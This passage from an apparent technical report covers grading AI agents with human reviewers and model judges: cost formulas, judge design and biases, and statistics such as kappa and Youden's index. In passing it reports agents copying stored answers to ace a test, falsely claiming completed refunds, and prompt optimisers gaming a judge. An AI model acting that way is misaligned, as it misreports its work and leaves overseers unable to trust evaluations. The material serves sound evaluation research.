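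Before this, Penda had audited an earlier version of the tool. Its quality team read 100 random cases, comparing the clinician's notes before and after the tool's advice, and scored the advice from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 cases a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and one case had too little documentation to grade. Finding no harmful advice in 99 cases is compatible with a true rate of harmful advice of up to about 3%. Penda used the result to justify a wider pilot in which clinicians could ignore bad advice. The same result would be weak support for letting an agent act alone, and the reviewers were judging their own organisation's tool.

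OpenAI funded the 2025 study, and several of its researchers work for OpenAI or Penda. Agweyu and colleagues then tested almost the same tool in a trial that the Gates Foundation funded. An expert panel again gave better ratings to the records of clinicians who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those clinicians' patients and 2.0% of the control group, a difference that was not significant. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but a team shouldn't assume that better grades for an agent's work mean better results for its customers.

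### What the reviews cost

The cost of grading is

runs × minutes per run ÷ 60 × hourly pay × gradings per run

At 15 minutes each, 400 runs take 100 hours. The table uses two invented pay rates, $30 an hour for a trained support worker and $150 for a specialist such as a physician or lawyer:

| Work | Hours | At $30 an hour | At $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 runs, graded once | 100 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
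| 400 runs, 100 of them graded twice | 125 | $3,750 | $18,750 |
| 400 runs, all graded twice | 200 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 1,280 runs, graded once | 320 | $9,600 | $48,000 |

Pay varies widely by field and country, so the team should use its own figure. For contractors, the team can multiply the hours by the quoted rate. For employees, the figure should include taxes and benefits, and time an engineer spends grading runs is time away from other work. Training, planted runs and adjudication add to the total, although adjudicating five disagreements at half an hour each would cost only $375 at the specialist rate.

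The last row shows the cost of a margin of error of about one percentage point. At $150 an hour, halving that margin would raise the cost from $48,000 to $192,000. Reviewing 400 runs a week at the same hourly rate costs $780,000 a year.

The cost of grading depends as much on how long each grade takes as on the expert's hourly pay, and a grade can take far more than 15 minutes. In *GDPval*, experts took over an hour on average to compare two pieces of work. If each grade took exactly an hour, having a specialist grade each of 400 runs once would cost $60,000. Labelling every step, as the OSWorld-Pro annotators did, can take far longer.

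A team can time its reviewers on 20 or 30 runs before it sets a budget. The average time is a better basis for the budget than the median, because a few long runs can take up much of the total. If 18 runs take 10 minutes each and two take an hour each, the median is 10 minutes but the average is 15, so a budget based on the median would be a third too low.

### Ways to spend less

Support workers can grade first and pass the difficult runs to an expert. If they grade all 400 runs for $3,000 and experts review 40 of them for $1,500, the total is $4,500, compared with $15,000 for experts to grade every run. But support workers can only escalate problems they notice. If they confidently pass a fifth of the 14 failures, about three will never reach an expert.

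The expert could also grade 40 runs chosen at random from the 360 or so that the support workers passed, which would bring the total to $6,000. In most weeks those 40 runs would contain none of the missed failures. It would take about ten weeks to find three, so the team would learn slowly how much its first reviewers miss. This arrangement works best when non-experts can at least recognise which runs are difficult, and they may not recognise a wrong answer about a drug dose as difficult if it is confident and well written.

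Experts could instead write the grading rule and have others apply it. Twenty hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000 once, and support workers could then grade for $3,000 a week. A model can write the first draft. In the study by Hisada and colleagues, the Japanese specialists started from a model's draft and rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. Other physicians, who didn't know where each criterion came from, approved 93.6% without changes. These results may partly reflect how easy it is to accept a polished draft.

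This loses the expert's judgement about cases the rule doesn't cover. A support worker can check whether an agent told a customer to see a doctor, but may not notice that it ignored a dangerous symptom missing from the rule. A better rule doesn't guarantee consistent grades either. In the HealthBench data, the criterion physicians were applying explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed. The expert should therefore remain available for rulings and grade a few random runs each week to find gaps in the rule.

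The third option is to keep the experts but give them fewer runs. Reviewing 100 runs instead of 400 cuts the specialist bill from $15,000 to $3,750. With three failures in 100 runs, the Wilson interval would be 1.0% to 8.5%, compared with 2.1% to 5.8% for 14 failures in 400. The smaller sample can still reveal a disastrous release but can settle little else, and reporting the interval makes this limit clear. If the team also has a good model judge, it can recover some of the lost precision by combining the judge's grades with the experts'.

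A smaller sample may even be better if reviewers use the time saved to grade each run twice. With the invented reviewers from the start, grading 400 runs once gives an estimate that is about 1.2 points too high on average, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Grading 200 runs twice and settling the disagreements takes about the same time. The standard error rises to 1.3 points, but the estimate is only 0.1 points too low on average. If the reviewers were nearly always right, grading 400 runs once would be better, so it makes sense to measure disagreement before dividing the budget.

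## Setting up a model judge and limiting its biases

Having people grade all 20,000 of the support agent's weekly runs would cost $150,000 a week, at 15 minutes a run and $30 an hour. A model judge can grade them for far less, but its mistakes often lean in one direction, so grading more runs doesn't average them out. The team can prevent some of these mistakes through the judge's design and has to test for the rest.

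### From a stored run to a verdict

A judge consists of a language model, a prompt and a small program that connects them to the stored runs. For each run:

1. The program collects the trace and the evidence a human reviewer would see, such as the refund policy in force that day and the payment record.
2. It puts them into a prompt with the part of the grading rule to apply and a few worked examples.
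3. The model writes its reasons, citing steps in the trace, and then a verdict of pass, fail or "can't tell".
4. The program reads the verdict. If it is missing or malformed, the program tries again and then sends the run to a person.
5. It stores the verdict and reasons with the version numbers of the model, prompt and rule.

A rule written for people usually needs more detail before a model can apply it. The third statement in the refund rule requires everything the agent told the customer about the refund to match the policy and the payment record. As a prompt, it might read:

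> List every claim the agent made to the customer about a refund. For each claim, cite the record that supports it, or write "none". Then answer FAIL if any claim has no support or contradicts a record, and PASS if every claim has support. If a record you need is missing, answer CAN'T TELL. Ignore tone, length and anything unrelated to refunds.

The worked examples should include borderline runs that the policy owner has already settled, such as the parcel left with a neighbour.

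The judge also needs the whole run. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk and made 300 faulty runs, each by inserting one fault into a copy of a correct run. A small open model given only the customer's request and the final reply couldn't detect faults in four categories that left the reply unchanged. It flagged between 34% and 76% of them, but it flagged the correct originals just as often. When given every step and told to check each one, the same model caught all 200 of those faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs. The faults were simple and artificial, and with only 100 correct runs, the true false-flag rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

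Showing the judge one step at a time seems to work less well than showing it the full run. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) graded phone agents on 1,094 criteria. A judge that looked at each screenshot alone wrongly marked 188 criteria as met, compared with 79 for a judge that saw the full run. The step-by-step judge counted a criterion as met if any one screenshot seemed to show it, so each extra screenshot gave it another chance to be wrong.

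Model judges return malformed answers often enough to affect the result. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), about 9.7% of the judges' outputs had missing or mismatched fields. If such answers were equally common among the support team's failed runs, and the team's program treated them as passes, about 67 of the week's 690 failures would go uncounted.

### Separate questions joined by logic

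Grading can use one broad question, such as "Did this run pass?", or several narrow ones. Meta's system, described in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, uses narrow ones. Its *atomic judges* run in parallel, and each returns a yes or no with reasons. A separate *aggregation graph* of fixed rules turns their answers into one of the seven end states.

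The graph first checks whether the customer's request was clear, whether the agent understood it, and whether the agent dealt properly with any spam. Valid conversations then go to three groups of judges:

| Group | What the judges look for | What the graph does with the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's capability | Invented facts, wrong actions, skipped procedures, unsupported types of content, failed tools or searches | Any one fault counts as a model-capability gap |
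| Business information | Missing or conflicting information from the shop | A problem counts as a knowledge-coverage gap unless an exemption applies |
| Outcome | Whether the agent finished the task, handed it over well or offered an alternative | Helps to separate full from partial resolution |

In the case of the customer with the broken kettle, the request was clear and the agent understood it, so the run reaches all three groups. The judge for invented facts finds that the agent promised a refund that doesn't exist. The business-information judges find nothing missing, because the shop's policy covers broken goods. The graph therefore returns "model-capability gap only".

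This design is easier to repair because the team can see which answer was wrong. If reviewers find that the judge for invented facts keeps flagging delivery times that appear in the shop's terms, an engineer can rewrite that prompt and rerun only that question. If the company changes its definition of a partial resolution, the engineer can edit the graph and recalculate the results from stored answers without calling a model again. With one broad question, either change means rewriting the whole prompt and regrading everything, and the new prompt may change verdicts that were already right.

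A question can still be too broad for one judge. Meta's check for missing information splits a conversation into the customer's separate requests and judges each one. If a customer asks about a refund, a warranty and opening hours, each request is checked separately.

However, combining judges also combines their false flags. If five capability judges each wrongly flag 1% of good runs, and their errors are independent, 4.9% of good runs will get at least one false flag. At 2% each, the share rises to 9.6%, far above the agent's true failure rate. Each new question therefore has to catch enough extra failures to justify its false flags.

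It is also unclear whether narrow questions give a more accurate failure rate. Luo and Gao didn't compare their system with a single broad judge. In *iOSWorld*, the share of runs that met every criterion was within about 2.3 percentage points of the share that passed overall, but the same judge gave both answers in one response. The better-supported reason to split the rule is that it lets the team find and fix mistakes.

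### What code should check instead

Code should check anything that the stored records can settle. The fourth statement in the refund rule requires an identity check before any money moves, so a program can compare the times of the identity check and refund tool calls. It can also check that the refund went to the right order and matched the amount the eligibility tool approved. A program gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run.

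Judges make mistakes even on questions like these. In *iOSWorld*, the judge disagreed with people on 11.8% of the 127 criteria about whether the agent had sent, submitted or confirmed something, and on 15.1% of the criteria about whether it had reported the right information. In a live product, a database record could settle many cases of the first kind, but the second kind is harder to check with code.

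Mohammadi compared the judges with a program containing eight fixed rules. The program caught every fault in four of the six categories, including refunds without an eligibility check and refunds of the wrong amount, and raised no false alarms on the 100 correct runs. But it missed every invented promise, because none of its rules covered the agent's reply. The support team could therefore use code for identity checks and payments, use a judge for what the agent told the customer and whether the policy allowed the refund, and fail a run if either finds a violation.

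### Judges that look things up

The judges described so far read a fixed package of evidence, which can leave out a fact they need to grade the run correctly. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists "invisible state change" among the reasons judges mark successful runs as failures. For example, an agent may delete an item from a database when nothing on the screen shows the deletion.

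A judge can instead have its own tools. For a refund, it could query the payment system, read the policy and look up the customer's earlier orders before giving a verdict. For a coding task, it could open the changed files and run the tests. Mohammadi cites a 2025 study by Zhuge and colleagues in which a judge that inspected intermediate work did better than an ordinary model judge.

Such a judge needs read-only access, or it could change the records it is checking. It should also see the records as they stood when the run ended, because a colleague may have issued the missing refund the next morning. Looking up records adds model calls, so this judge makes most sense for costly runs or ones the ordinary judge marked "can't tell".

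Checking only the final state isn't enough either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues on a customer-service benchmark that checks the final records. Agents had broken a procedure in 27% to 78% of the runs it counted as successes, for example by skipping a required policy check.

The team should also prevent the judge from accessing human labels and earlier verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that could browse files during a test of contract analysis. They found stored answers from earlier runs and copied them, scoring 47 out of 47. Without access to the files, the same system scored 68.1%. A judge with similar access could copy the reviewers' verdicts and appear to agree with them perfectly.

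### What judging costs

Model providers charge by the *token*, a piece of text that averages somewhat less than an English word, and usually charge more for output than for input. The cost of judging is

runs × calls per run × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose a typical support run is 6,000 tokens long, the instructions, policy and examples add another 2,000, and the judge outputs 500. The table uses assumed list prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for a small model, and $5 and $25 for a large one. Prices change often, so a team should use its provider's current prices in the formula.

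| Work | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 runs, one call each | $21 | $105 |
| 20,000 runs, one call each | $210 | $1,050 |
| 2,000 runs, four calls each | $84 | $420 |
| 20,000 runs, four calls each | $840 | $4,200 |

A rule with four separate questions would take four calls per run. Even then, using the small model to grade the whole week's runs would cost about as much as 112 reviews by support workers. Replacing two of the questions with code would halve that cost.

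Judging a random tenth of the runs adds sampling error. The hypothetical judge from the start of the report flags 7.6% of runs, and a sample of 2,000 would give that figure a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The judge's own errors already make the figure more than four points too high, so the extra precision from judging every run helps little until the team has corrected for them. The bigger advantage of judging every run is that the judge would flag 552 real failures for the team to investigate, instead of about 55.

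Hidden reasoning and long runs can raise the cost sharply. Some models generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers generally bill it as output. If the large model produced 3,000 reasoning tokens per run, the $1,050 in the table would become $2,550. Long runs increase the input. In *iOSWorld*, a text description of the screen added about 3,100 tokens to each step, and the best agent averaged 34 steps. A judge that read all of those descriptions would take in about 105,000 tokens per run, so the input for 20,000 such runs would cost around $2,100 with the small model and $10,500 with the large one.

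### Leniency towards wrong work

Jain and colleagues, mostly at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged the feedback, and people graded the feedback from six of them. Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which in this report's terms is a false-flag rate below 4% and a sensitivity below 25%.

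A judge like that can look very good when failures are rare. With a sensitivity of 25% and a false-flag rate of 4%, it would give the right verdict on about 94% of the support agent's runs. It would report a failure rate of 4.7%, not far from the true 3.45%. But it would miss about 518 of the 690 failures, and more than 80% of its flags would be false.

One likely reason is that wrong work often looks right. Good and bad feedback on a student's program may read equally well, so to reject the bad feedback, a judge has to work out what the program does. Judges also excuse faults they have noticed. Wahi describes a judge that gave 4 out of 5 to code that silently discarded every error, describing this as defensive programming.

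The models in the Singapore study were no newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current ones may do better. However, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the Singapore team's summary of the work, notes that a model's public ranking didn't predict how well it caught mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also rejected about 16% of the valid feedback.

Some judges are too strict. When Jang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge 128 phone-agent runs, it wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 27. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini was more accurate. An instruction to "be strict" could therefore make some judges less accurate.

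The team can test for leniency by running the judge on failures that people have already confirmed and reporting the share it catches separately from its overall accuracy. To reduce leniency, the team can ask the judge for evidence of success, as the refund prompt does, and give it examples of plausible-looking failures. Using several judges and letting a minority of them veto a pass also helps, but this method still missed most of the invalid feedback in the Singapore study.

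### Preference for related models

A judge may favour work from its own model or another model from the same developer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found this bias even when judges used clear yes/no criteria. They chose criteria that a program could check, such as whether a piece of code passed a test, so they knew every correct verdict. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' failures. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

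On coding problems, eight of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1. Most of those ratios were between 1.2 and 2.2, but GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time, so it must rarely have passed other models' failures, and dividing by such a small number produces a large ratio. On a test of following instructions, only two judges showed a statistically clear preference.

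Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer does little to stop a judge from favouring its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the name removed only about 8% of the bias. The judge may prefer a familiar style, or it may miss a mistake because it has the same gap in knowledge that caused it.

The evidence for this bias is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable preference for a model's own output. Jang and colleagues also compared their OpenAI judge with one from Google, and the Google judge passed OpenAI's agents slightly more often than the OpenAI judge did. The bias seems to depend on the models and the task, so it makes sense for a team to test its own judge.

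A test for whether a judge favours related models should compare it with human graders and with unrelated judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, measures how much more a judge favours a related model than human graders do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated control judges. The subtraction separates favouritism from a general tendency among judges to favour that model's work. The remaining difference was positive for most pairs of judge and model.

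The bias matters most to a support team when its agent switches to a different model. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the current agent's failures but only 70% after the agent moves to the judge's own model family. The weekly count of failed runs would fall by 69 even though the agent hadn't improved. Using a judge from another developer is the simplest precaution. Combining judges from several families also reduces the bias, though Pombal and colleagues found that doing so doesn't eliminate it.

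### Length, style and order

Long, neatly formatted answers that use the expected vocabulary tend to look competent, whether or not they are right. Wahi ran a program that rewrote an agent's instructions to get higher scores from a judge. The judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain legal terms, so the program made the agent begin every explanation with standard wording full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding problems in contracts. A milder version of this effect may explain why clinicians in the Penda Health study wrote longer notes while a model was checking them.

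A team can test whether a judge favors longer or more polished replies by taking 50 graded runs, rewriting the agent's replies to be longer or more polished without changing any facts, and counting how many verdicts change. If many do, the prompt should tell the judge to extract the facts first and assess only those. Code checks also help because style doesn't affect them. More generally, text inside a run can influence the judge that grades it.

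When a judge compares two pieces of work, the order in which it sees them can sway its choice. In *Language Model Council* (2024), a study of 20 models, the average judge favoured whichever answer came first in 30% of comparisons and whichever came second in about 21%, so its choice was consistent in only about half. Newer models may be more consistent, but the bias is easy to measure by running each comparison in both orders and counting how often the choice reverses.

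Pombal and colleagues also use both orders to correct the result. If the judge picks different winners, they record a tie. If it picks a winner in one order and a tie in the other, the winner stands. This doubles the number of judge calls. They also found much stronger self-preference in paired comparisons than in yes/no grading. To measure a failure rate, the team can avoid paired comparisons by grading each run alone.

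### Believing the agent's own account

Advani calls it *false success* when an agent claims to have finished a task but the records show otherwise, as in the kettle case. In simulated customer-service runs with agents from eight model families, false success accounted for 45% of failures in the airline runs and 47% in the shop runs.

Five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, tried to tell false successes from real ones. They were measured by *AUROC*, the chance that a judge finds a random false success more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the best result was 0.65. Judges gave markedly higher completion scores to runs with confident wording, such as "successfully", whether or not the agent had completed the task. Advani tried removing the closing message, removing everything the agent wrote, adding a checklist, asking the judge to go step by step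 and supplying the full task specification, but none of these changes raised the AUROC above 0.65.

That seems to conflict with the results for Mohammadi's judge, which caught every fault that left the reply unchanged, but those faults were visible as wrong steps. In other runs, Mohammadi left the steps correct and added one of four false promises to the reply. The same judge always flagged one of these promises but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. A judge that checks tool calls well may therefore still fail to compare the agent's promises with those calls.

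Advani recommends training a simple statistical classifier on labelled runs to pick out suspicious ones. Using patterns in the words, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen before, but it had some advantage because Advani had also used the wording of the closing messages to label the false successes. A similar classifier reached 0.95 on a different set of tasks, where neither the labels nor the classifier used the agent's prose. A support team that finds 14 failures of all kinds in 400 reviews would need months to collect enough examples to train a classifier.

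For promises about refunds, the team can use the text search described earlier, which needs no training examples. For other claims, the team can test the judge with Mohammadi's paired method. The team takes 50 good runs, makes a copy of each in which the promised action never happened, and subtracts the judge's flag rate on the originals from its flag rate on the copies. If the judge flags 40 copies and 5 originals, the difference is 70 percentage points. If it flags 40 of each, the difference is zero, and the judge has not detected the missing actions.

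### Criteria that the rule doesn't contain

Judges sometimes fail a run for something the team never asked about. Wahi describes a contract clause that contained an illegal three-year term and a stray semicolon. The agent correctly reported the term as the main problem, but the judge failed it for not reporting the semicolon. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* also found judges applying stricter standards than the benchmark's own definition of success. The judge model was presumably trained on many descriptions of good work, and it fills gaps in the rule with its own standards.

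Coded checks can have the same problem when a programmer adds an unnecessary requirement. Mohammadi tried a rule that required the agent's tool calls to follow a set sequence. It caught all 50 faults of the kind it was meant to catch, but it also flagged 27 of 47 real agent runs that had broken none of the original rules. Many unwritten criteria probably cause fewer false alarms, but a team can't tell without reading the reasons for its judge's verdicts.

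A team can start with runs that the judge failed and people passed, and match each of the judge's reasons to a statement in the rule. The prompt can also require the judge to cite the number of the statement the agent broke, so that a program can send any failure without a valid number to a person. With a separate field for "other concerns", the judge can record a complaint about tone without failing the run. If the same legitimate concern keeps appearing there, the policy owner can add it to the rule.

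### Separating several biases at once

These biases can overlap. If the judge passes more runs from a new version of the agent, the new version may be better, its replies may be longer, or the judge may favour its model. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, propose a way to separate these effects. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit one statistical model to all the human and machine grades. Adapted to pass/fail verdicts, it could look like this:

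log-odds of a fail = b₀ + b₁ × judge + b₂ × new version + b₃ × judge × new version

The *log-odds* is the logarithm of the chance of a fail divided by the chance of a pass. "Judge" is 1 when the model graded the run and 0 when a person did, and "new version" is 1 for runs of the new version and 0 for runs of the old one. b₁ measures how much stricter the judge is than people on the old version, b₂ measures how people's grades changed between versions, and b₃ measures how much the gap between the judge and people changed between versions. Adding terms for reply length and for length multiplied by "judge" shows whether long replies affect the judge's grades more than people's.

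Suppose human reviewers fail 4% of runs from each version, while the judge fails 8% of the old version's runs and 5% of the new one's. The judge's grades alone would suggest a large improvement. In the statistical model, b₂ is zero and b₃ is about −0.5, so the apparent improvement comes from the judge. With 400 runs of each version, though, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

Dubois and colleagues use a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each effect. In one of their examples, graders seemed to disagree badly, but their agreement rose substantially once the analysis adjusted for each grader's general strictness. A team that finds this can make the same adjustment instead of replacing the judge. All their examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but don't show how well it performs on real grades. The method also can't determine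 whether the human graders were right.

### Rewriting the prompt

When a judge disagrees with people, it is natural to try explaining the rule better. Wahi did this over six rounds with a judge that scored the quality of 54 collections of code from 1 to 5. The table shows how many scores exactly matched the reference score and the average size of the error.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
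|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rule | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on scores for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to verify the work step by step | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on scores for another kind of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of explaining the rule better achieved almost nothing. The sixth round helped by making the model give its reasons before its score, with no change to the rule's wording. According to Wahi, a model that writes the score first then produces reasons to justify it. The prompt that Jang and colleagues published asks for the verdict before the reasons, so it might benefit from the same change.

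The evidence for this is thin, however. Round 6 had only three more exact matches than the original prompt. People had scored just 15 of the 54 collections, and a model tuned to match them had scored the other 39, so most of the test measured how closely one model agreed with another. Models that reason before they answer may also gain less from the change. It is still worth trying because it takes almost no effort.

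The team also has to check that a better prompt works on runs it wasn't written for. Wahi tuned a prompt on 15 collections until 80% of its scores matched, but only 52% matched on all 54. If the 15 were among the 54, the prompt matched on 16 of the other 39, or 41%. A support team that rewrites its judge's prompt until the judge agrees with reviewers on 30 refund runs could see a similar drop in agreement on other runs, so it should keep some graded runs away from whoever writes the prompt.

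A program that rewrites the judge's prompt can also choose a broken prompt because it lowers the measured error. In an early version of Wahi's system, the program replaced the entire grading rule with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer contained any scores, so the software filled in a 3 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real scores had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system selected this prompt as its best one, and nobody noticed the problem until a person read the prompt.

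## Checking the judge against human reviewers

A team can test how far to trust a model judge by comparing its verdicts with human reviewers' reference labels on the same runs. The percentage of runs on which the judge and the reviewers agree is almost useless as a measure when failures are rare.

### Why raw agreement misleads

The hypothetical judge flags 80% of failed runs and 5% of good ones. In a week of 20,000 support runs, of which 3.45% fail, it flags 552 failures and passes about 18,344 good runs, so it agrees with the reference labels 94.5% of the time. A program that passed every run without reading it would agree 96.6% of the time, so a team that chose its grader by raw agreement would choose that program over the judge.

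Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them flags a run:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here human reviewers flag 3.45% of runs and the judge flags 7.6%. If both flagged runs at random at those rates, they would agree about 89.5% of the time. They actually agree 94.5% of the time, so the judge's kappa is (94.5 − 89.5) / (100 − 89.5), or about 0.48. A program that passes every run has a kappa of 0.

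Kappa also has a problem, because it depends on the mix of failed and good runs. Suppose the team tests the same judge on 100 failed runs and 100 good ones. The judge is right about 80 of the failures and 95 of the good runs, so raw agreement drops to 87.5%. Chance agreement drops further, to 50%, so kappa rises to 0.75.

| | Judge, random runs | Judge, half-failed set | Program that passes everything, random runs |
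|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 94.5% | 87.5% | 96.6% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| False-flag rate | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Sensitivity minus false-flag rate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

On the verbal scale that many papers use for kappa, this judge would go from "moderate" to "substantial" agreement without any change to the judge. A kappa is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the share of failures in the sample.

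### Sensitivity minus false-flag rate

The last row of the table is *Youden's index*, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for diagnostic tests. Meta's paper *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* calls it the *net detection rate* and uses it as the main measure of a judge. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that flags good runs as often as failed ones scores 0, and one that flags good runs more often scores below 0.

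Unlike kappa, the index doesn't change just because a sample contains more failures. It also shows how much of a real change the judge's count will register, because on average

share flagged = false-flag rate + net detection rate × failure rate

If the support agent's failure rate rose by two points, from 3.45% to 5.45%, the share flagged would rise by only 1.5 points, from 7.6% to 9.1%. With a net detection rate of 0.25, that share would rise by half a point, which a team could easily mistake for noise.

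This works only if the judge's error rates stay the same. If the new version of the agent makes more convincing false promises and the judge's sensitivity falls to 60%, the same two-point rise in failures would raise the share flagged by only 0.4 points. Luo and Gao therefore re-estimate the index whenever the product, the traffic, the guidelines or the judge changes.

The index also doesn't show the balance between the two kinds of error. A judge that caught 95% of failures and wrongly flagged 20% of good runs would score 0.75 too, but it would flag about 4,500 runs a week, of which 15% would be real failures. The original judge flags about 1,500 a week, of which 36% are real failures. A team should report both rates along with the index.

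Meta's experience is a good argument for auditing the whole system. One set of judges had been in production for more than a year, and the measures for its individual parts looked acceptable, but the first audit of the whole system gave a net detection rate of −0.02 for faults by the agent. By the last reported audit, that rate had risen to 0.55, and the rate for missing business information had risen from 0.30 to 0.69. Meta changed the judges, the guidelines and the reviewers' training during that time, so nobody can tell which change helped. In a continuous series for one agent, the gains later levelled off.

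### Finding enough failures for the check

A random sample of 400 support runs contains about 386 good runs and 14 failures. If the judge wrongly flags 19 of the good runs, the 95% Wilson interval for its false-flag rate is 3% to 8%, which is fairly precise. If it catches 11 of the 14 failures, the interval for its sensitivity is 52% to 92%. The team would learn little about whether the judge misses a tenth of the failures or nearly half.

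If the judge caught 80 of 100 confirmed failures, the interval would be 71% to 87%. The team can save confirmed failures from each week's random sample until it has enough. Failures from complaints are quicker to collect, but they may be easier for the judge to catch than failures customers never noticed. Artificial failures may also be too easy to catch.

Reading a larger share of the runs that the judge flagged finds more failures, but it distorts estimates of the judge's accuracy unless the calculation corrects for it. Suppose the judge's true sensitivity is 80% and its false-flag rate is 5%, and reviewers read 200 runs that it flagged and 200 that it passed. On average, they would find about 73 failures among the flagged runs and one or two among the others. A direct calculation from these 400 runs would put the judge's sensitivity at 98% and its false-flag rate at 39%.

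The weighting described earlier removes this bias. But each run from the passed group would then represent about 92 runs, so the sensitivity estimate would depend heavily on whether reviewers happened to find one missed failure or three.

### A judge that invented a rule

*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) describes what can happen when nobody checks a judge. The system generates questions about a telecom customer database and writes queries to answer them in SQL, the standard database language. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then judged whether each query answered its question. The approved pairs go into a tool with about 30 daily users and into the training data for in-house models. The audit began because analysts kept finding sensible queries that the judge had rejected for poor reasons.

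Two of the researchers labelled 234 queries, most of which the judge had rejected, and found 42 faulty and 192 good. The judge had flagged 36 of the faulty queries (a sensitivity of 86%) and 148 of the good ones (a false-flag rate of 77%). Its kappa was 0.04, and its net detection rate works out at 0.09. On another 200 queries, which the paper describes as a uniform random sample, its kappa was 0.42.

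That gap probably arose because the researchers drew the 234 queries mainly from those the judge had flagged, so the set included many of its false alarms. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that 0.04 isn't the typical rate in production. The mix of good and faulty queries doesn't explain the gap, because the paper's figures imply that about 18% were faulty in both sets.

The 200 may not be a simple random sample either. Another judge, Qwen3.6-27B, had sorted them into groups of exactly 140, 20 and 40 with its three possible verdicts. It rejected 20% of this set but only about 10% of the pool, which suggests that somebody chose a fixed number from each group. The 0.42 is probably closer to normal performance than the 0.04, but a random week of work might give a different figure.

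Most of the false flags occurred because the judge mistook legitimate values in one database column for errors. The column records customer grades as letters from A to E, or "z" for "not provided". The judge saw the first ten rows of each query's result, and when an E, a "z" or an empty value appeared there, it often rejected the query for including "invalid grades", although the question didn't require excluding them.

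Liu and colleagues attribute 98 of the 148 false flags, or 66%, to this invented rule. They had a language model classify the false flags again, and it identified 68% of the same cases. They call this second model independent, but it was also gpt-4o-mini, the model under audit. The 66% is therefore a rough figure.

The researchers then tried four new prompts on the 234 queries:

| Prompt | Kappa | Faulty queries caught | Good queries wrongly flagged |
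|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 86% | 77% |
| Reason step by step first | 0.32 | 29% | 4% |
| Define what is and isn't a fault | 0.33 | 42% | 11% |
| Remove the preview of results | 0.37 | 40% | 7% |
| Flag only a breach of a condition stated in the question | 0.23 | 26% | 7% |

Removing the preview corrected 93 of the 98 false flags about grades, which supports the researchers' diagnosis. But with every new prompt, the judge went from too strict to too lenient and missed most of the faulty queries. Raw agreement rose from 34% to about 83% without the preview, but passing every query would have scored 82%.

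The last prompt resembles a precaution suggested earlier for support runs, which requires the judge to cite the statement in the rule that the agent broke. Such an instruction can stop a judge from inventing criteria, but the last prompt came with a large drop in sensitivity. A team that adds one should measure sensitivity before and after.

A better model helped far more than a better prompt:

| Judge | Kappa, 234 queries | Kappa, 200 queries | Cost per 1,000 queries |
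|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.04 | 0.42 | $0.40 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | $1.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | $30 |

The comparison on the 234 queries is a little unfair to gpt-4o-mini, because the researchers selected those queries largely from its flags. But it also came last on the other set. Prompt wording mattered much less for the two strongest judges. Opus's kappa stayed between 0.64 and 0.79 with all five prompts, and Qwen's stayed between 0.67 and 0.79 with the four the paper reports.

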